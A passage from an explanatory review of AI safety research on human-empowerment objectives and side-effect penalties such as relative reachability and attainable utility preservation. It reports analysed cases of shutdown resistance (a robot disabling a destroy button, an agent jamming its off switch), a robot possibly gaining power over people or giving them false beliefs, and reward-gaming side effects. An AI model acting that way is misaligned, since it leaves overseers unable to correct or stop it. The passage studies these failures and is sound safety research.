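| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under this definition, any drop in a bystander's influence counts, so the rates measure how often bystanders lose influence but not how much they lose. In one layout, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it didn't help the user.

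The two objectives diverged most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

A joint objective adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Of 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the joint one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

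The most developed recent proposal drops channel capacity altogether. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that it has no clear connection to achieving goals and ignores human error. A robot that maximized it would offer people as many options as possible, however confusing, and see no need to confirm an order. They define a person's power as

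$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the person's chance of attaining a possible goal $g$ from state $s$, with a discount for delay. They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. Without delay, two goals that the person can attain for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give 0 bits.

The robot doesn't try to learn which goals people have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, explains that people's preferences change and that observation can't fully reveal them. The robot's objective combines people's power across individuals and over time, with extra weight for those who have the least. At one setting, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to another person who also started with 1 bit.

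Heitzig and Potham analyse several small cases. In one, people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts. In another, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It enables the pause button for most settings, unless people would use either button too often or depend too heavily on the robot's help. It disables the destroy button because destroying the robot would permanently reduce what people can achieve.

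Even a drive that counts only human power can therefore lead a robot to resist permanent shutdown. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, or give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. They haven't yet tested the proposal in large environments with real people, and they call for independent attempts to make it fail.

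### Penalties for irreversible change

A designer can also keep an ordinary task and add a general penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $d$ measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

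In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent's behavior depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent every irreversible change, including those that people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo the good it has done. It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to fall and break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, and by including delayed effects.

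The measure of deviation matters too. If the agent pays a fixed penalty whenever it can't return to the baseline, breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from state $s$, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

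This penalty could keep a PI maximizer out of the cycle room, but only with a suitable baseline. The open room and the cycle room have 12 states between them, and entering the cycle makes four of them unreachable, so the deviation is 1/3. If the penalty applies at every step relative to the agent's starting state, a weight above 3 outweighs the extra bit of PI. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only once, which has no effect on a long-run average, so the agent enters the cycle room.

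Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards led agents to avoid side effects in simple worlds, though nobody had specified what counted as a side effect.

The two measures penalize an agent differently for jamming its off switch. If the agent does nothing, the person turns it off, and it can then reach very few states. If it jams the switch, it can reach more. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so the penalty for jamming is almost zero. Attainable utility preservation normally penalizes gains as well, so it discourages jamming.

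Both measures are computed from what the agent itself could reach or achieve, and the penalty doesn't cover a vase that the agent's description of the world leaves out. Yang and colleagues add that the agent can still be able to reach a state after a bystander has lost all influence over whether it occurs.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three further weaknesses of attainable utility preservation. The agent has to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary reward, the designer has no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and the method gives no formal guarantee. The paper's own method replaces those computations with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight while the agent runs. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but a limit on the rate gives little protection against an event that does lasting harm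 even if it happens only once, such as the permanent loss of an off switch.
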